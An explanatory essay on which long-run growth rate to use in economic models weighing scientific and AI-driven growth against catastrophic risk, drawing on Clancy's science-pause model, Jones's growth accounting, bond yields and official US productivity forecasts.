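# Choosing the long-run growth rate in models of AI and existential risk

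## What the growth rate does in a model of growth and catastrophe

Some economists build models that weigh the income gains from new technology against the risk that it will one day help kill a great many people. Any such model needs a figure for how fast incomes grow, and the obvious candidate is the US historical rate. US income per person (the country's output divided by its population, adjusted for inflation) has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, according to *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023).

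*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) uses 1% instead. Matt Clancy, an economist at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wanted to know whether speeding up science would do more good than harm. He starts from the same 2% and credits half of it to scientific and technological progress. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the rest came from changes such as women entering the workforce and more people going to college. Clancy expects other factors to keep adding about 1% a year, but "since this growth is baked in, we can usually ignore it" when comparing policies. This is reasonable, although in some comparisons the other growth does matter.

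The catastrophe in Clancy's model is an engineered pandemic. He supposes that biology will at some point advance far enough for small groups to design viruses deadlier than anything in nature, and that from then on everyone will face a slightly higher chance of dying each year. He leaves out misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, because AI progress comes mostly from large companies outside academic science, so a policy for improving science has less to do with it. He does include a small chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends stop being a guide, and most of that chance comes from the arrival of transformative AI. He also thinks AI could help people who lack years of laboratory training to misuse biology.

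### Two futures that differ in one policy

A model used to judge a policy has to get the difference between two futures roughly right, even if it gets both futures somewhat wrong. Economists call comparing two futures that are alike except for one decision a counterfactual comparison. Clancy compares a world where science carries on as usual with one where it stops for a year and then restarts. He uses the difference between them to measure the value of a year of science, not to propose a pause.

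Clancy took the idea from Jones and Summers (2020), *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Benjamin Jones, not the Charles Jones quoted above). They imagined stopping all innovation for a year and then resuming the same projects. The economy would reach every later level of productivity one year late, so if productivity normally grows by g percent a year, people would be g percent poorer in every later year. Clancy's version stops only science, meaning research into how the world works. Firms can still develop products from what scientists already know, so he assumes that, decades later, growth from technological progress drops from 1% to 0.75% for one year and then returns to 1%.

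Suppose, leaving out the delay, that someone earns $50,000 today and that the slow year comes first:

| Years from now | Income, no pause | Income, one slow year | Gap in dollars | Gap in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,500 | $50,375 | $125 | 0.25% |
| 10 | $55,231 | $55,094 | $137 | 0.25% |
| 50 | $82,232 | $82,028 | $204 | 0.25% |

The growth rates differ in one year only, yet the incomes never meet again. The gap stays at a quarter of a percent.

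If schooling and other sources add a further 1% a year to both incomes, they reach about $135,241 and $134,906 after 50 years. The gap has grown to $335 because both people are richer, but it is still a quarter of a percent. Clancy's term "baked in" means that the extra growth multiplies both incomes by the same amount, so the percentage difference between them doesn't change.

Whether a model can take a source of growth as given depends on the decision being modelled. In a model of whether to expand universities, the policy would change growth from schooling, so a modeller could not leave it out.

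Clancy assumes that the gap is permanent, which is simpler and more favourable to science than letting it shrink. In *Social Returns to Productivity Growth* (Davidson 2022), the percentage gain from a burst of extra research shrinks towards zero over time. Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so a year of additional work partly uses up discoveries that later researchers would have made anyway. The same should apply to a pause. The easy ideas missed during the idle year are still there when work resumes, so researchers should make up some of the lost progress. Davidson estimates that new ideas become about five times as hard to find each time productivity doubles, and finds that most of the benefit of today's research arrives within a century.

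### Levels, growth rates and productivity

The slow year in the table has a level effect, meaning it permanently lowers income but doesn't change the later growth rate. A growth effect would change the rate itself, so the gap between the two incomes would widen every year. The two effects are easy to confuse because a level effect that raises income gradually looks just like faster growth until it is complete.

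Rising schooling is the standard example of a temporary source of growth. Suppose that each extra year of education makes a worker 5% more productive, an illustrative figure that *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) applies to researchers. If average schooling rises from 12 years to 16 over four decades, incomes grow about half a percentage point faster per year during that period. When schooling stops rising, the extra half point disappears. People remain about 22% richer than they would have been without the extra schooling, but a forecast that extended the earlier trend would overestimate later growth.

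Economists try to exclude such effects with a measure called total factor productivity, or TFP. They take the growth of output, subtract what they can explain by more machines and buildings, more hours of work and a more skilled workforce, and call the remainder TFP growth. The remainder includes gains from new ideas, since a better method gets more output from the same people and machines. It also includes gains that involve no new invention, such as the rise in output when talented people who were once shut out of a profession can enter it. TFP is therefore a rough measure of technological progress.

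Growth accounting can also understate what technology does for incomes. Davidson imagines a drug that makes everyone slightly better at their jobs. This raises output directly, but it also helps people build more machines, which raises output again. Growth accounting may count the second gain as growth in capital, although the drug caused it. Davidson multiplies the first gain by about 1.5 to include the second. The share of growth attributed to new ideas therefore depends on whether the gain from extra machines is counted under technology or capital.

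### What extra income is worth

A model that weighs money against deaths needs a common unit. Economists use utility, a measure of how well someone's life is going, and nearly always assume that an extra dollar adds less utility for a rich person than for a poor one.

Clancy and Davidson both use log utility, in which utility rises with the logarithm of income. A given percentage rise in income is then worth the same to anyone, so $50 adds as much welfare for a person living on $500 a year as $5,000 does for a person living on $50,000. Raising one person's income by 10% is also worth about as much as raising a thousand people's incomes by 0.01%, so a tiny benefit from science can add up to a large total when it is spread over billions of people.

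To compare income with health, Clancy values a year of healthy life today at 2 units, on a scale where a 1% rise in income for a year adds about 0.01. The quarter of a percent of income at stake in his pause is then worth 0.0025 units per person per year, or roughly eleven hours of healthy life at today's incomes.

We can safely ignore baked-in growth in the table because it assumes log utility. The dollar gap was bigger in the richer world ($335 against $204), but each dollar mattered less there. These two effects cancel exactly under log utility, but not under other assumptions. Economists measure how quickly extra income loses its value with a number called curvature, written γ. The value of one more dollar is inversely proportional to income raised to the power γ, and log utility is the case γ = 1. If γ is 2, someone twice as rich values an extra dollar a quarter as much, and an extra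 1% half as much. The same quarter of a percent, 50 years from now, would then be worth about 39% less in the world with the additional baked-in growth.

Curvature also determines how much good wealth can do. With log utility, each doubling of income adds the same amount, without limit. With γ = 2 there is a ceiling, and unlimited wealth is worth only twice as much as the first doubling. This difference matters a great deal when faster growth puts everybody's life at risk. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024) weighs growth from AI against extinction and finds that log utility can justify gambles with a one-in-three chance of ending humanity. With γ at 2 or more, the same kind of model justifies only much smaller risks.

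### Three places where the figure enters

A growth figure can set how much income a policy adds or removes. In Clancy's model, a one-year pause in science removes a quarter of 1% growth, or a quarter of a percentage point. If he had entered 2% and kept the same share, the pause would have removed half a point, and the income benefits of science would have doubled. That would be a mistake, because it would assume that a pause in research also kept people out of college. For this purpose, the figure should include only growth that the policy can affect, and the case for using 1% rather than 2% is strongest here.

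The growth rate also determines how rich future people will be, and so how much a year of their lives counts. Clancy adds the logarithm of income growth to the 2 units that a year of life is worth today. Fifty years out, a year of life is worth about 2.5 units at 1% growth, or about 3 if the other 1%, the baked-in growth, is included. Every future death is then a fifth greater loss, and preventing one through medical research is worth a fifth more. Which effect is larger depends on the rest of the model, but the baked-in growth no longer cancels out. Clancy leaves it out here too, using the same 1% in his formula for future utility.

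He is somewhat uncomfortable with the formula, since it implies that saving a rich person's life does more good than saving a poor person's. He accepts it because in his model everyone alive in a given year has the same income, and because he discounts the future steeply enough that the lives of wealthy descendants never outweigh those of people alive now.

In models of AI, the growth rate also describes how good life would be without the technology. Someone deciding whether to accept a risk of extinction in return for very fast growth has to know what they would give up by refusing. Stanford GSB's account of Jones's model compares the AI boom with the ordinary American record, in which real income per person doubled in 40 years. Over that time, income slightly more than doubles at 2% a year but rises by only about half at 1%. The lower rate makes the world without AI look poorer and the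 gamble more tempting, so using Clancy's 1% here would bias the comparison towards AI. The baseline should include whatever growth comes from schooling or from more people working, since people who turn down the technology would still get it.

Growth that happens regardless of the policy drops out of a comparison between two futures when the same people are alive in both and are a fixed percentage richer in one. It doesn't drop out if the policy changes how many people survive, because those who die don't benefit from later growth.

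### Where growth came from and whether it can last

Clancy calls the non-technological half of past growth "temporary boons". The word "temporary" can blur the distinction between where growth came from (new ideas or something else) and whether that source can last.

Growth from rising schooling does not come from new ideas, and it cannot last because schooling cannot rise for ever. But growth from ideas can be temporary too. For decades rich countries have put a growing share of their people and output into research, and this has produced more ideas. That share has to level off eventually, so Jones describes this source of growth as also inherently temporary. In semi-endogenous growth theory, the school of thought he belongs to, incomes can keep growing in the long run only if the number of researchers keeps growing, which in turn depends on population. On this view, the part of past growth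 that could last is about 0.3% a year, far below Clancy's figure.

So 1% is an estimate of how much growth came from ideas, not of how much will last, though Clancy's discussion shifts between the two. He first says that if the temporary boons have run out, technology alone can produce only 1% growth. A few lines later he says that other factors will probably supply another 1%. He therefore moves from forecasting slow growth to forecasting business as usual, with half of that growth set aside as irrelevant to the decision.

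His argument about the pause in science needs the second reading, which supports most of it. But he subtracts the quarter of a percentage point from growth more than 70 years from now, because he thinks science takes that long to raise the income of the average person in the world. The argument therefore requires ideas to still be adding 1% a year by then, and they may be adding much less if research effort has long since stopped rising.

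## Measuring past growth and the case for extending the two-percent trend

The 2% figure comes from Jones's chart of US income per person over the past 150 years. The chart uses a ratio scale, where every doubling takes up the same height, so the step from $4,000 to $8,000 is as tall as the step from $32,000 to $64,000. Steady percentage growth makes a straight line on this scale, and faster growth makes a steeper one. A line rising 2.0% a year fits the American record closely. Growth at that rate makes people nearly 20 times as rich after 150 years.

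Growth has been less steady over shorter periods. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Fernald and Jones, 2014) reports that income grew 1.76% a year from 1870 to 1929 and 2.23% a year from 1929 to 2007. Growth was especially fast from 1950 to 1973, at 2.50%, and then slowed to 1.82% until 1995. Small differences in the rate compound over long periods, so 150 years of growth would multiply income by about 14 at 1.76% and by about 27 at 2.23%.

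Part of the speed-up after 1929 comes from changes in measurement. Statisticians got better at removing inflation, and they began to count some intellectual investments as output. The older numbers are also less reliable. According to the Social Security Administration's *The Long-Range Economic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026), the government began measuring national income only in the mid-1930s and output in the 1940s, and later estimated both back to 1929. For earlier years, economists rely on historical reconstructions. The agency therefore looks only at the last 65 years when it chooses its assumptions. Clancy also avoids the weakest data, because his 2.0% is the average since the 1950s.

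### Total output, output per hour and income per person

People often quote growth rates without saying what is growing. Total output, or GDP, is everything the economy produces. Output per hour, or labour productivity, is GDP divided by hours worked. Income per person is GDP divided by the whole population, including children and retired people.

The three can grow at different rates. According to the Social Security Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026), total US output grew 2.8% a year between 1969 and 2019. Output per hour grew 1.60% a year, employment grew 1.35%, and the average working week shrank by 0.20%. Nearly half of the growth therefore came from having more workers, which increases total output without increasing output per hour. Income per person rises with output per hour, but also when a larger share of the population has a job.

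Productivity figures in the news can also mislead, because they usually cover only "nonfarm business", which leaves out government and nonprofit organisations. Statisticians mostly value the output of government and nonprofits at what it costs to produce, so measured output per hour in those sectors hardly changes. From 1959 to 2024, output per hour grew 2.03% a year in nonfarm business but 1.78% in the whole economy.

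Clancy's 2% is the growth rate of income per person. A 2% forecast for total output would imply slower growth in income per person if the population were growing, and a 2% forecast for nonfarm business productivity might too.

### Why the United States, and not the world

Clancy wants to know how fast incomes grow at the technological frontier, meaning in countries that already use the best available methods. Such countries cannot get much richer by copying others, so their growth depends more on new ideas. He uses the United States as a stand-in for the frontier.

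Using the Penn World Tables, a dataset of comparable national incomes, Clancy finds that world income per person rose from $5,760 in 1970 to $16,552 in 2019, or 2.2% a year. American income per person grew about 1.9% a year in the same data, so the world average rose from 23% of the American average to 26%.

The extra growth includes catching up, which happens when poorer countries adopt machines and methods that richer ones already have. A factory that installs 30-year-old equipment can greatly raise its workers' output without anyone inventing anything. Catching up has been very uneven. Liu and McKibbin (2025), in *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy*, report that since 1960 income per person has grown nearly tenfold in upper-middle-income countries and fourfold in high-income ones, but has barely changed in low-income countries. The world average combines all three groups, and its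 growth should slow as the successful countries approach the technology of the richest ones.

Clancy uses the 2.2% for a different purpose, to help estimate how slowly the benefits of new technology spread. He calculates that if world growth continued at that rate, the average person would take 62 years to reach the American income of 2019.

### The case for extending the line

The best argument for assuming 2% growth is that extending the trend from early data would have given a good long-run forecast, even to someone who knew nothing about electricity, antibiotics or computers. Income fell far below the trend during the Great Depression but later returned to it. Jones points out that electricity, the internal combustion engine and semiconductors all automated large parts of the economy, yet none of them permanently raised growth above the trend.

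The trend has also continued after periods when it seemed to have ended. Output per hour in the whole US economy grew 2.78% a year from 1948 to 1973 and only 1.28% from 1973 to 1995. An economist in 1995 had 22 years of evidence that growth had permanently slowed. Growth then averaged 2.48% over the next ten years, before falling to 1.36% between 2005 and 2024. Someone who updated their long-run forecast after each of these changes would have done worse than someone who never updated it.

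This argument is strong for the next few decades but weaker for the period that matters in Clancy's model, which is more than 70 years away. Nobody knows exactly why growth has been so steady. Jones suggests that a major new technology every few decades may have sustained it, in which case the forecast depends on more of them arriving at a similar pace. A trend can also look steady until temporary sources of growth, such as rising schooling, run out.

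Choosing the United States also makes the growth record look more reassuring than it should. We look at it because it is the frontier now, but early in the twentieth century Britain was substantially richer, and by 1929 the positions had reversed. Fernald and Jones warn that the American experience may therefore understate uncertainty, since other countries have often seen lasting changes in both the level and the growth of income.

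### What bond yields say about growth

Clancy also uses interest rates to support the 2% figure. Inflation-protected government bonds pay a real yield, meaning a return on top of inflation, and long-term yields should reflect how fast investors expect the economy to grow. He infers long-run growth of 2.6% in total output from interest rates, subtracts 0.5% for population growth, and gets 2.1% per person.

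The reasoning starts with saving. If people expect to be much richer later, an extra dollar will mean less to them then than it does now, so they have less reason to save. Borrowers must offer them a higher return. In its simplest form the relationship is:

real interest rate = ρ + γ × growth in income per person

Here ρ is impatience, or how much less people care about welfare next year than this year, and γ is curvature. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) give an example with log utility (γ = 1) and impatience of 1%. If people are certain that incomes will grow 2% a year, the real interest rate is 3%. If they expect 30% growth, the rate is 31%.

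To get growth from a yield we have to run this backwards, and the answer depends heavily on two numbers that nobody can observe directly. Suppose the real yield is 2.6%:

| Impatience (ρ) | Curvature (γ) | Growth implied by a 2.6% yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 2.6% |
| 1% | 1 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 2 | 0.8% |

Economists would find the assumptions in all three rows normal enough. The formula also usually uses growth per person, so it isn't obvious that Clancy should subtract population growth at all.

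A bigger problem is that yields move far more than anyone's view of long-run growth does. Axios (2023) reported that the real yield on five-year bonds had risen from 1.07% in April to 2.47% a few months later, although economic data had come in largely as expected. With log utility and constant impatience, that rise would mean that investors had raised their growth forecasts by 1.4 percentage points. Rogoff (2024) notes that the real yield on ten-year bonds fell by roughly three percentage points after the 2008 financial crisis and averaged around zero. Taken literally, a yield of zero with 1% impatience would mean that investors expected incomes to shrink by 1% a year.

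Yields can change for many other reasons. When the ten-year real yield passed 2% in 2023, DeLong (2023) listed higher military spending, investment in green technology, and an AI investment boom among the possible causes. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) attributes higher interest rates partly to faster productivity growth and partly to government debt. Gormsen and Lazarus (2025), in *Equity Duration and Interest Rates*, split changes in long-run real rates into changes in expected growth (the only part Clancy needs), changes in uncertainty, and a remainder that comes from pure discounting.

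History doesn't show much of a link either. The Social Security Trustees give both figures for each of the last six complete business cycles:

| Cycle | Growth in output per hour | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1969–73 | 2.64% | 1.6% |
| 1973–79 | 1.06% | −1.0% |
| 1979–90 | 1.40% | 5.1% |
| 1990–2001 | 1.84% | 4.1% |
| 2001–07 | 2.18% | 2.0% |
| 2007–19 | 1.20% | 0.8% |

The highest interest rates came in a decade of poor productivity growth, and the correlation across the six cycles is only about 0.2. The test is imperfect because these are the returns savers actually got after inflation, and inflation in the 1970s surprised many of them. But the economics blog Econbrowser describes a study with a longer dataset that found a similar correlation, 0.23, between growth and real interest rates across US business cycles. It became −0.23 when the researchers dropped two cycles. Across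 countries, they found a correlation of 0.42, but it became negative without Australia.

Bond yields are useful for ruling out extreme growth expectations. If investors were confident of 30% growth, real rates would probably be far above the 5% ceiling that Chow and colleagues report in their data. But the difference between 1% and 2% growth corresponds to only about one percentage point of yield, and yields can move that much in half a year for unrelated reasons. Even the longest of these bonds mature decades before the benefits in Clancy's model arrive. His 2.1% is compatible with the trend but adds very little to the case for it.

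### The slowdown, and Japan

The most direct evidence against extending the two-percent trend is the recent slowdown in total factor productivity (TFP) growth, the part of economic growth not explained by changes in capital, hours and skills. Jones reports that TFP in US private business grew 1.1% a year from 1990 to 2003 and 0.6% a year from 2003 to 2022.

The slowdown is worse in manufacturing, where output is easier to measure. Manufacturing TFP growth dropped from 1.6% to 0.4%, and since 2005 there has been essentially none. This makes it harder to attribute the slowdown to statistics that miss the value of free online services such as search engines and social media, because that omission should matter much less in manufacturing.

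The 0.6% figure may not be much of a problem for Clancy's assumption that technology adds 1% a year. Multiplying by 1.5, as Davidson does to account for the extra machines, raises 0.6% to 0.9% and 1.1% to about 1.65%. These figures cover private business only, and the effect on the whole economy would be somewhat smaller. Still, 1% looks like a fair estimate for the last two decades and a cautious one for the 1990s. The slowdown is a bigger problem for the 2% figure, since it suggests that a large part of the trend has already weakened.

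A slow patch of about 20 years can end, as the 1973–95 slump did, but a country can also leave its growth path and stay off it, as Japan did. Japanese income per person peaked at 86% of the American level in 1995 and had fallen to 75% by the time Fernald and Jones wrote, which means it grew roughly 0.8 percentage points a year more slowly than American income. In standard theory, an economy should eventually return to its old path after a financial crisis, as the American one did after the Depression. Fernald and Jones admit that Japan is hard to explain with the theory they use.

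Ageing probably accounts for some of the fall, since income per person drops when a smaller share of people are of working age, even if each hour of work produces as much as before. The fall still matters for a model of welfare, because people's consumption depends on income per person.

### What the data for 2025 and 2026 can show

American productivity growth has recently looked much stronger. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put growth in nonfarm business output per hour at an annualised 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025, which is the growth that would result if that quarter's pace lasted a year. Output per hour was up only 1.9% from a year earlier.

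The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) later raised its estimate of productivity growth in the third quarter of 2025 to 5.2%. It cut its fourth-quarter estimate from an initial 2.8% to 1.8%, which left growth for 2025 as a whole at 2.1%, according to Truflation's *Labor Productivity Shows Solid Increase Despite Q4 Revisions* (2026). Quartz's *US worker productivity first quarter 2026 revised lower* (2026) reported that growth fell to 0.3% in the first quarter of 2026, revised down from a first estimate of 0.8%.

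Averaging over a few years smooths out this noise, but the result depends on the starting point. The Productivity Institute's *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds* (2026) gives growth of 2.0% a year since the end of 2019 but 1.3% since the start of 2021, because productivity jumped during the pandemic and then fell back. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, starts at the beginning of 2023 and gets 2.7%. All three figures describe the same series up to the same quarter, so an optimist and a pessimist could each cite an accurate figure and still differ by about a factor of two.

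The end of 2019 is the best starting point of the three because it was the peak of the last business cycle. After data revisions, growth since then has been about 2.2% a year. The Trustees' figure for the whole economy, government included, is 1.80% from 2019 to 2025. That is higher than the 1.20% of the previous cycle and almost exactly the average since 1959.

Six years is too short to estimate long-run growth precisely, as a rough calculation shows. CBO sees a two-thirds chance that total output will grow between 0.5% and 3.9% in 2026, a margin of 1.7 points either way. If every year had the same margin and the surprises were independent, the six-year average would still have a margin of about 0.7 points, and reducing it to a quarter of a point would take around 46 years. Real surprises aren't independent. Recoveries tend to follow recessions, which narrows the margin, but good and bad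 spells can also last for decades, which widens it. The strong growth in the ten years after 1995 was real, but it was a poor guide to the following 19 years.

So the recent data weaken the case that the slowdown is permanent. They can't tell us whether the long-run rate is 1.5% or 2%.

### What official forecasters expect

Most official forecasters put American growth a little below the old trend. *National debt projected to hit 175 GDP interest totals 99 trillion* (2026) summarises CBO's 30-year forecast, in which growth in total output slows from 2.4% in 2026 to 1.5% by the end and averages 1.7%. CBO expects the population to grow only 0.14% a year, from 349 million in 2026 to 364 million in 2056, so income per person would grow almost as fast as total output, at about 1.6% a year.

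The Social Security Trustees, who oversee the funds that pay public pensions, must project 75 years ahead. Based on the historical record of nonfarm business, their staff assume that output per hour will grow 2.00% a year in both nonfarm business and farming. They assume zero growth for government and nonprofits, whose measured productivity barely changes. Weighting the sectors by size gives 1.63% for the whole economy. With slightly shorter working weeks, output per worker grows about 1.6% a year, and so does income per person if the share of people with jobs stays the same.

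| Forecast | Years | Total output | Output per hour | Income per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | 2026–2056 | 1.7% | – | about 1.6% |
| Social Security Trustees, middle case | 2035–2100 | 1.7% | 1.63% | about 1.6% |
| Trustees, favourable case | 2035–2100 | 2.5% | 1.93% | – |
| Trustees, unfavourable case | 2035–2100 | 0.8% | 1.33% | – |

Other forecasts of output per hour vary more. The Social Security Administration lists 1.32% a year for 2035–2055 from CBO's 2025 outlook and 2.41% for 2035 from the White House budget office. Clancy cites the economist Robert Gordon, a well-known pessimist about innovation, who expects 1.2% from 2015 to 2040. AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* (2026) compares the administration's forecast of 3.0% growth with CBO's 1.8% through 2036, but the administration's figure is for total output, so it isn't comparable with the forecasts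 above. AEI also notes that CBO's forecast includes only 0.1 percentage points a year for AI.

The OECD (2025) expects growth in total world output to fall from about 2.9% a year now to 2.1% in the early 2040s and 1.3% in the second half of the century, because working-age populations will grow more slowly and emerging economies will have less catching up left to do. The projection assumes moderate damage from climate change. The 1.3% isn't directly comparable with Clancy's 2.2% for past world growth, which measures income per person rather than total output. The gap between the two measures should shrink, though, since the UN's medium projection shows world population growth falling below zero by 2100.

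Liu and McKibbin surveyed a decade of long-run projections and found that forecasters mostly agree about rich countries and disagree about poor ones. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the forecasters use similar models. Liu and McKibbin also argue that projections this long are scenarios, which work out what follows from a set of assumptions. Those assumptions usually leave out major technological breakthroughs and political upheavals. This omission suits Clancy's model fairly well, since he deals separately with the chance that the world changes beyond recognition, but it would be a serious fault in a prediction of the year 2100.

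Using 1.6% instead of 2% also has little effect on his results. Under his formula, a year of life 50 years from now is worth about 2.8 units if incomes grow 1.6% a year and 3.0 units if they grow 2%, a difference of 7%.

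## Splitting past growth into its sources

Only part of the growth in American incomes comes from new ideas, whether that growth is 1.6% or 2% a year. Economists estimate that part with growth accounting, which also produces TFP figures. Clancy gets his 1% from Jones's growth accounting. The method is mostly subtraction, so a mistake in one part always changes another.

### The production function

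Growth accounting starts from an equation that relates output to what goes into producing it. Fernald and Jones use this one:

Y = K^α × (A × h × N)^(1−α)

Y is total output, K is capital (machines, buildings and equipment), and N is the amount of labour, measured in hours. Human capital, h, is the factor by which a worker's skills multiply what an hour of work produces. A is the stock of ideas. The exponent α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. Economists usually set α at about one third, roughly the share of income that goes to the owners of capital.

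Doubling both capital and hours doubles output. Doubling the stock of ideas as well more than doubles output, because people can share ideas in a way they can't share machines. For example, a better way of growing wheat can help every farmer.

When quantities multiply, their growth rates add, and the exponents become multipliers:

growth in Y = α × growth in K + (1−α) × (growth in A + growth in h + growth in N)

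Statisticians can measure every term in the equation except A. In 1957 the economist Robert Solow proposed solving the equation for A, which makes growth in ideas whatever output growth is left after subtracting the contributions of the other terms. Economists call this the residual.

This version can understate how much ideas contribute to growth, as Davidson's example of the drug showed. If α is one third, a new method that raises A by 3% raises output by 2% with the same machines. When people then use their larger incomes to build 3% more machines, output rises by another 1%, which the equation counts as growth from capital.

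Jones avoids this by rearranging the equation around the ratio of capital to output. Dividing both sides by Y^α, raising them to the power 1/(1−α), and dividing by the population P gives:

Y/P = (K/Y)^(α/(1−α)) × A × h × (N/P)

In growth rates, this becomes:

growth in income per person = α/(1−α) × growth in K/Y + growth in A + growth in h + growth in N/P

Capital now makes a separate contribution only if it grows faster than output. In the example the two grew at the same rate, so the new method accounts for the full 3%. Davidson's multiplication by 1.5 makes the same adjustment, because 1/(1−α) is 1.5 when α is one third.

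TFP figures from different sources can therefore be in different units. Jones finds TFP growth of 1.3% a year since the 1950s, which would be about 0.9% in the units the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses for private business.

### Schooling and employment

Jones divides American growth since the 1950s as follows:

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Capital relative to output | 0 |
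| Human capital | 0.5 |
| Employment relative to population | 0.2 |
| TFP | 1.3 |
| – of which better allocation of talent and resources | 0.3 |
| – of which research intensity | 0.7 |
| – of which population growth | 0.3 |
| **Total** | **2.0** |

Capital contributes nothing because it has grown at about the same rate as output.

The human capital figure depends on how much a year of schooling raises productivity. Economists estimate this by comparing the pay of people with different amounts of schooling, and they typically get between 5% and 7%. Americans had about 4 years of schooling on average in 1900 and 13 by the end of the century, a gain of 0.9 years per decade. At a return of 6%, the calculation is:

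0.9 years per decade × 6% = 5.4% per decade, or about 0.5% a year

A 5% return to schooling would add 0.45 percentage points a year to growth in income per person, and a 7% return would add 0.63. Schooling therefore accounts for about a quarter of all growth in income per person.

The share of the population with a job rose from about 55% in 1950 to around 62% later, mainly because more women took paid work. That is an increase of about 13%, or 0.2% a year over six decades. Subtracting 0.5 and 0.2 from 2.0 leaves 1.3 points for TFP.

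### Better use of talent

TFP also depends on whether people and machines are where they are most productive. In Italy and Spain, TFP fell for two decades. Jones concludes that both countries must have been using their workers and capital less well, since neither can have forgotten how to make things. He therefore replaces A in the equation with A × M, where M is 1 when every resource is in its best use and lower otherwise.

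Jones's example of a low M is the career of Sandra Day O'Connor, later the first woman on the US Supreme Court. She graduated third in her class from Stanford Law School in 1952, but the only private-sector job she could get was as a legal secretary. White men made up 94% of American doctors, lawyers and managers in 1960, and 60% in 2010.

In *The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth*, Chang-Tai Hsieh, Erik Hurst, Charles Jones and Peter Klenow (2019) estimated how much this change added to growth. In their model, people have different aptitudes for different occupations and choose the one that offers them the most. The economists assume that talent for law or medicine is distributed the same way among women and men, and among Black and white Americans. So if women rarely become lawyers, or earn less when they do, the reason must be something other than talent, such as discrimination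 by employers, worse access to training, or social norms. The economists used data on who held which jobs, and at what pay, to estimate how large these barriers were and how far they fell. They then calculated how much less the economy would have grown if the barriers had stayed where they were in 1960.

"The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth" attributes 20% of growth in income per worker between 1960 and 2010, or about 0.3 percentage points a year, to better allocation of talent. The share rises to 40% for income per person, because lower barriers also brought more women into paid work. If income per person grew 2% a year, better allocation contributed about 0.8 percentage points of that.

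Jones uses the smaller figure, which makes sense because his accounts already have a separate line for employment. But allocation and employment together come to only 0.5 points. Some of the remaining 0.3 points probably belongs under schooling, since the barriers also kept people out of colleges and professional training.

The estimate depends on the assumed spread of talent. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, point out that the type of distribution Hsieh and his colleagues use predetermines how much less able the newcomers to a growing occupation are. If an occupation pays 1% more for the same ability, the average ability of the people in it always falls by 1%. This assumption makes the equations easy to solve, but it means that the fall in ability is not estimated from the data, even though it affects how much the economy gains when people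 change occupations.

However, Mark Bils and colleagues (2020) found that American manufacturing had become worse at putting resources where they are most productive, although they think measurement error may explain at least two-thirds of the apparent decline. Jones says the 0.3 is provisional and very uncertain. If the true figure were zero, ideas would account for 1.3 points of growth instead of 1.0.

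### Growth from ideas

The remaining 1.0 points come from new ideas. To split them between research intensity and population growth, we need an equation for how people produce ideas. Fernald and Jones use:

new ideas per year = c × R × A^φ

R is the number of researchers and c is a constant. The exponent φ describes how the existing stock of ideas affects the search for new ones. If φ is positive, old discoveries make new ones easier to find, as calculus did in physics. If φ is negative, new ideas get harder to find as the stock grows.

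Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas:

growth in A = c × R ÷ A^(1−φ)

For this rate to stay constant, R has to grow as fast as A^(1−φ). The number of researchers must therefore grow (1−φ) times as fast as the stock of ideas. Turning this around:

growth in A = θ × growth in R, where θ = 1/(1−φ)

Jones writes θ as γ, but a different letter avoids confusion with curvature. The number of researchers is the number of workers multiplied by the share of them who do research, so:

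growth in A = θ × (growth in research intensity + growth in the workforce)

Jones sets θ to one third, so research effort must grow 3% a year for ideas to grow 1%. He also assumes that the workforce grows 1% a year. Workforce growth then contributes a third of a percentage point to the growth of ideas, which leaves two-thirds of a point for research intensity. This requires the share of workers doing research to have risen by 2% a year. Jones gets this 2% from his other assumptions and doesn't measure it separately.

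A θ of one third is a reasonable choice for the economy as a whole. Bloom, Jones and colleagues treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by how productive they are, and find that research productivity has been falling. For example, the number of transistors on a computer chip grew about 35% a year for decades, but by the end, doubling it took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Even so, chips were an easy case, with a θ of about 5, compared with about 0.15 for corn and soybeans and about a third for the whole American economy.

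### How Clancy reaches one percent

Clancy removes the growth that doesn't come from new ideas:

2.0 − 0.5 (schooling) − 0.2 (employment) − 0.3 (better allocation) = 1.0

The rest comes from research intensity, at 0.7 points, and population growth, at 0.3. Population growth counts as technological progress here because it means growth in the number of people looking for ideas.

Clancy describes the 1.0% as growth from "TFP alone", but TFP growth in Jones's accounts is 1.3%. Clancy's figure excludes the 0.3 percentage points that come from better allocation, so anyone updating it with newer TFP data would have to subtract those 0.3 points again.

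The 1% is also an average over more than half a century, and Jones notes that figures for the years since 2003 would be lower. TFP growth in private business since then has been about 0.9% a year in his units. If better allocation still supplied 0.3 points of that, ideas supplied only about 0.6 points. Nobody has a good estimate of recent gains from allocation, so the contribution from ideas could be anywhere from well below 1% to about 1% a year.

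### Why another set of accounts gives a higher figure

Fernald and Jones attribute much more growth to research, even though one of them produced the other accounts too. They cover 1950 to 2007 and credit research intensity with 1.2 points a year, or 58% of all growth. Fernald and Jones also circulated a draft with slightly different figures:

| Percentage points a year | Jones | Fernald and Jones | Fernald and Jones, other draft |
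|---|---|---|---|
| Human capital | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Employment | 0.2 | – | – |
| Better allocation | 0.3 | – | – |
| Research intensity | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Population growth | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| **All growth from ideas** | **1.0** | **1.6** | **1.7** |

Fernald and Jones don't count better allocation as a separate source of growth, so their figure for ideas includes any gains from it. This explains 0.3 of the 0.6-point gap between the main versions.

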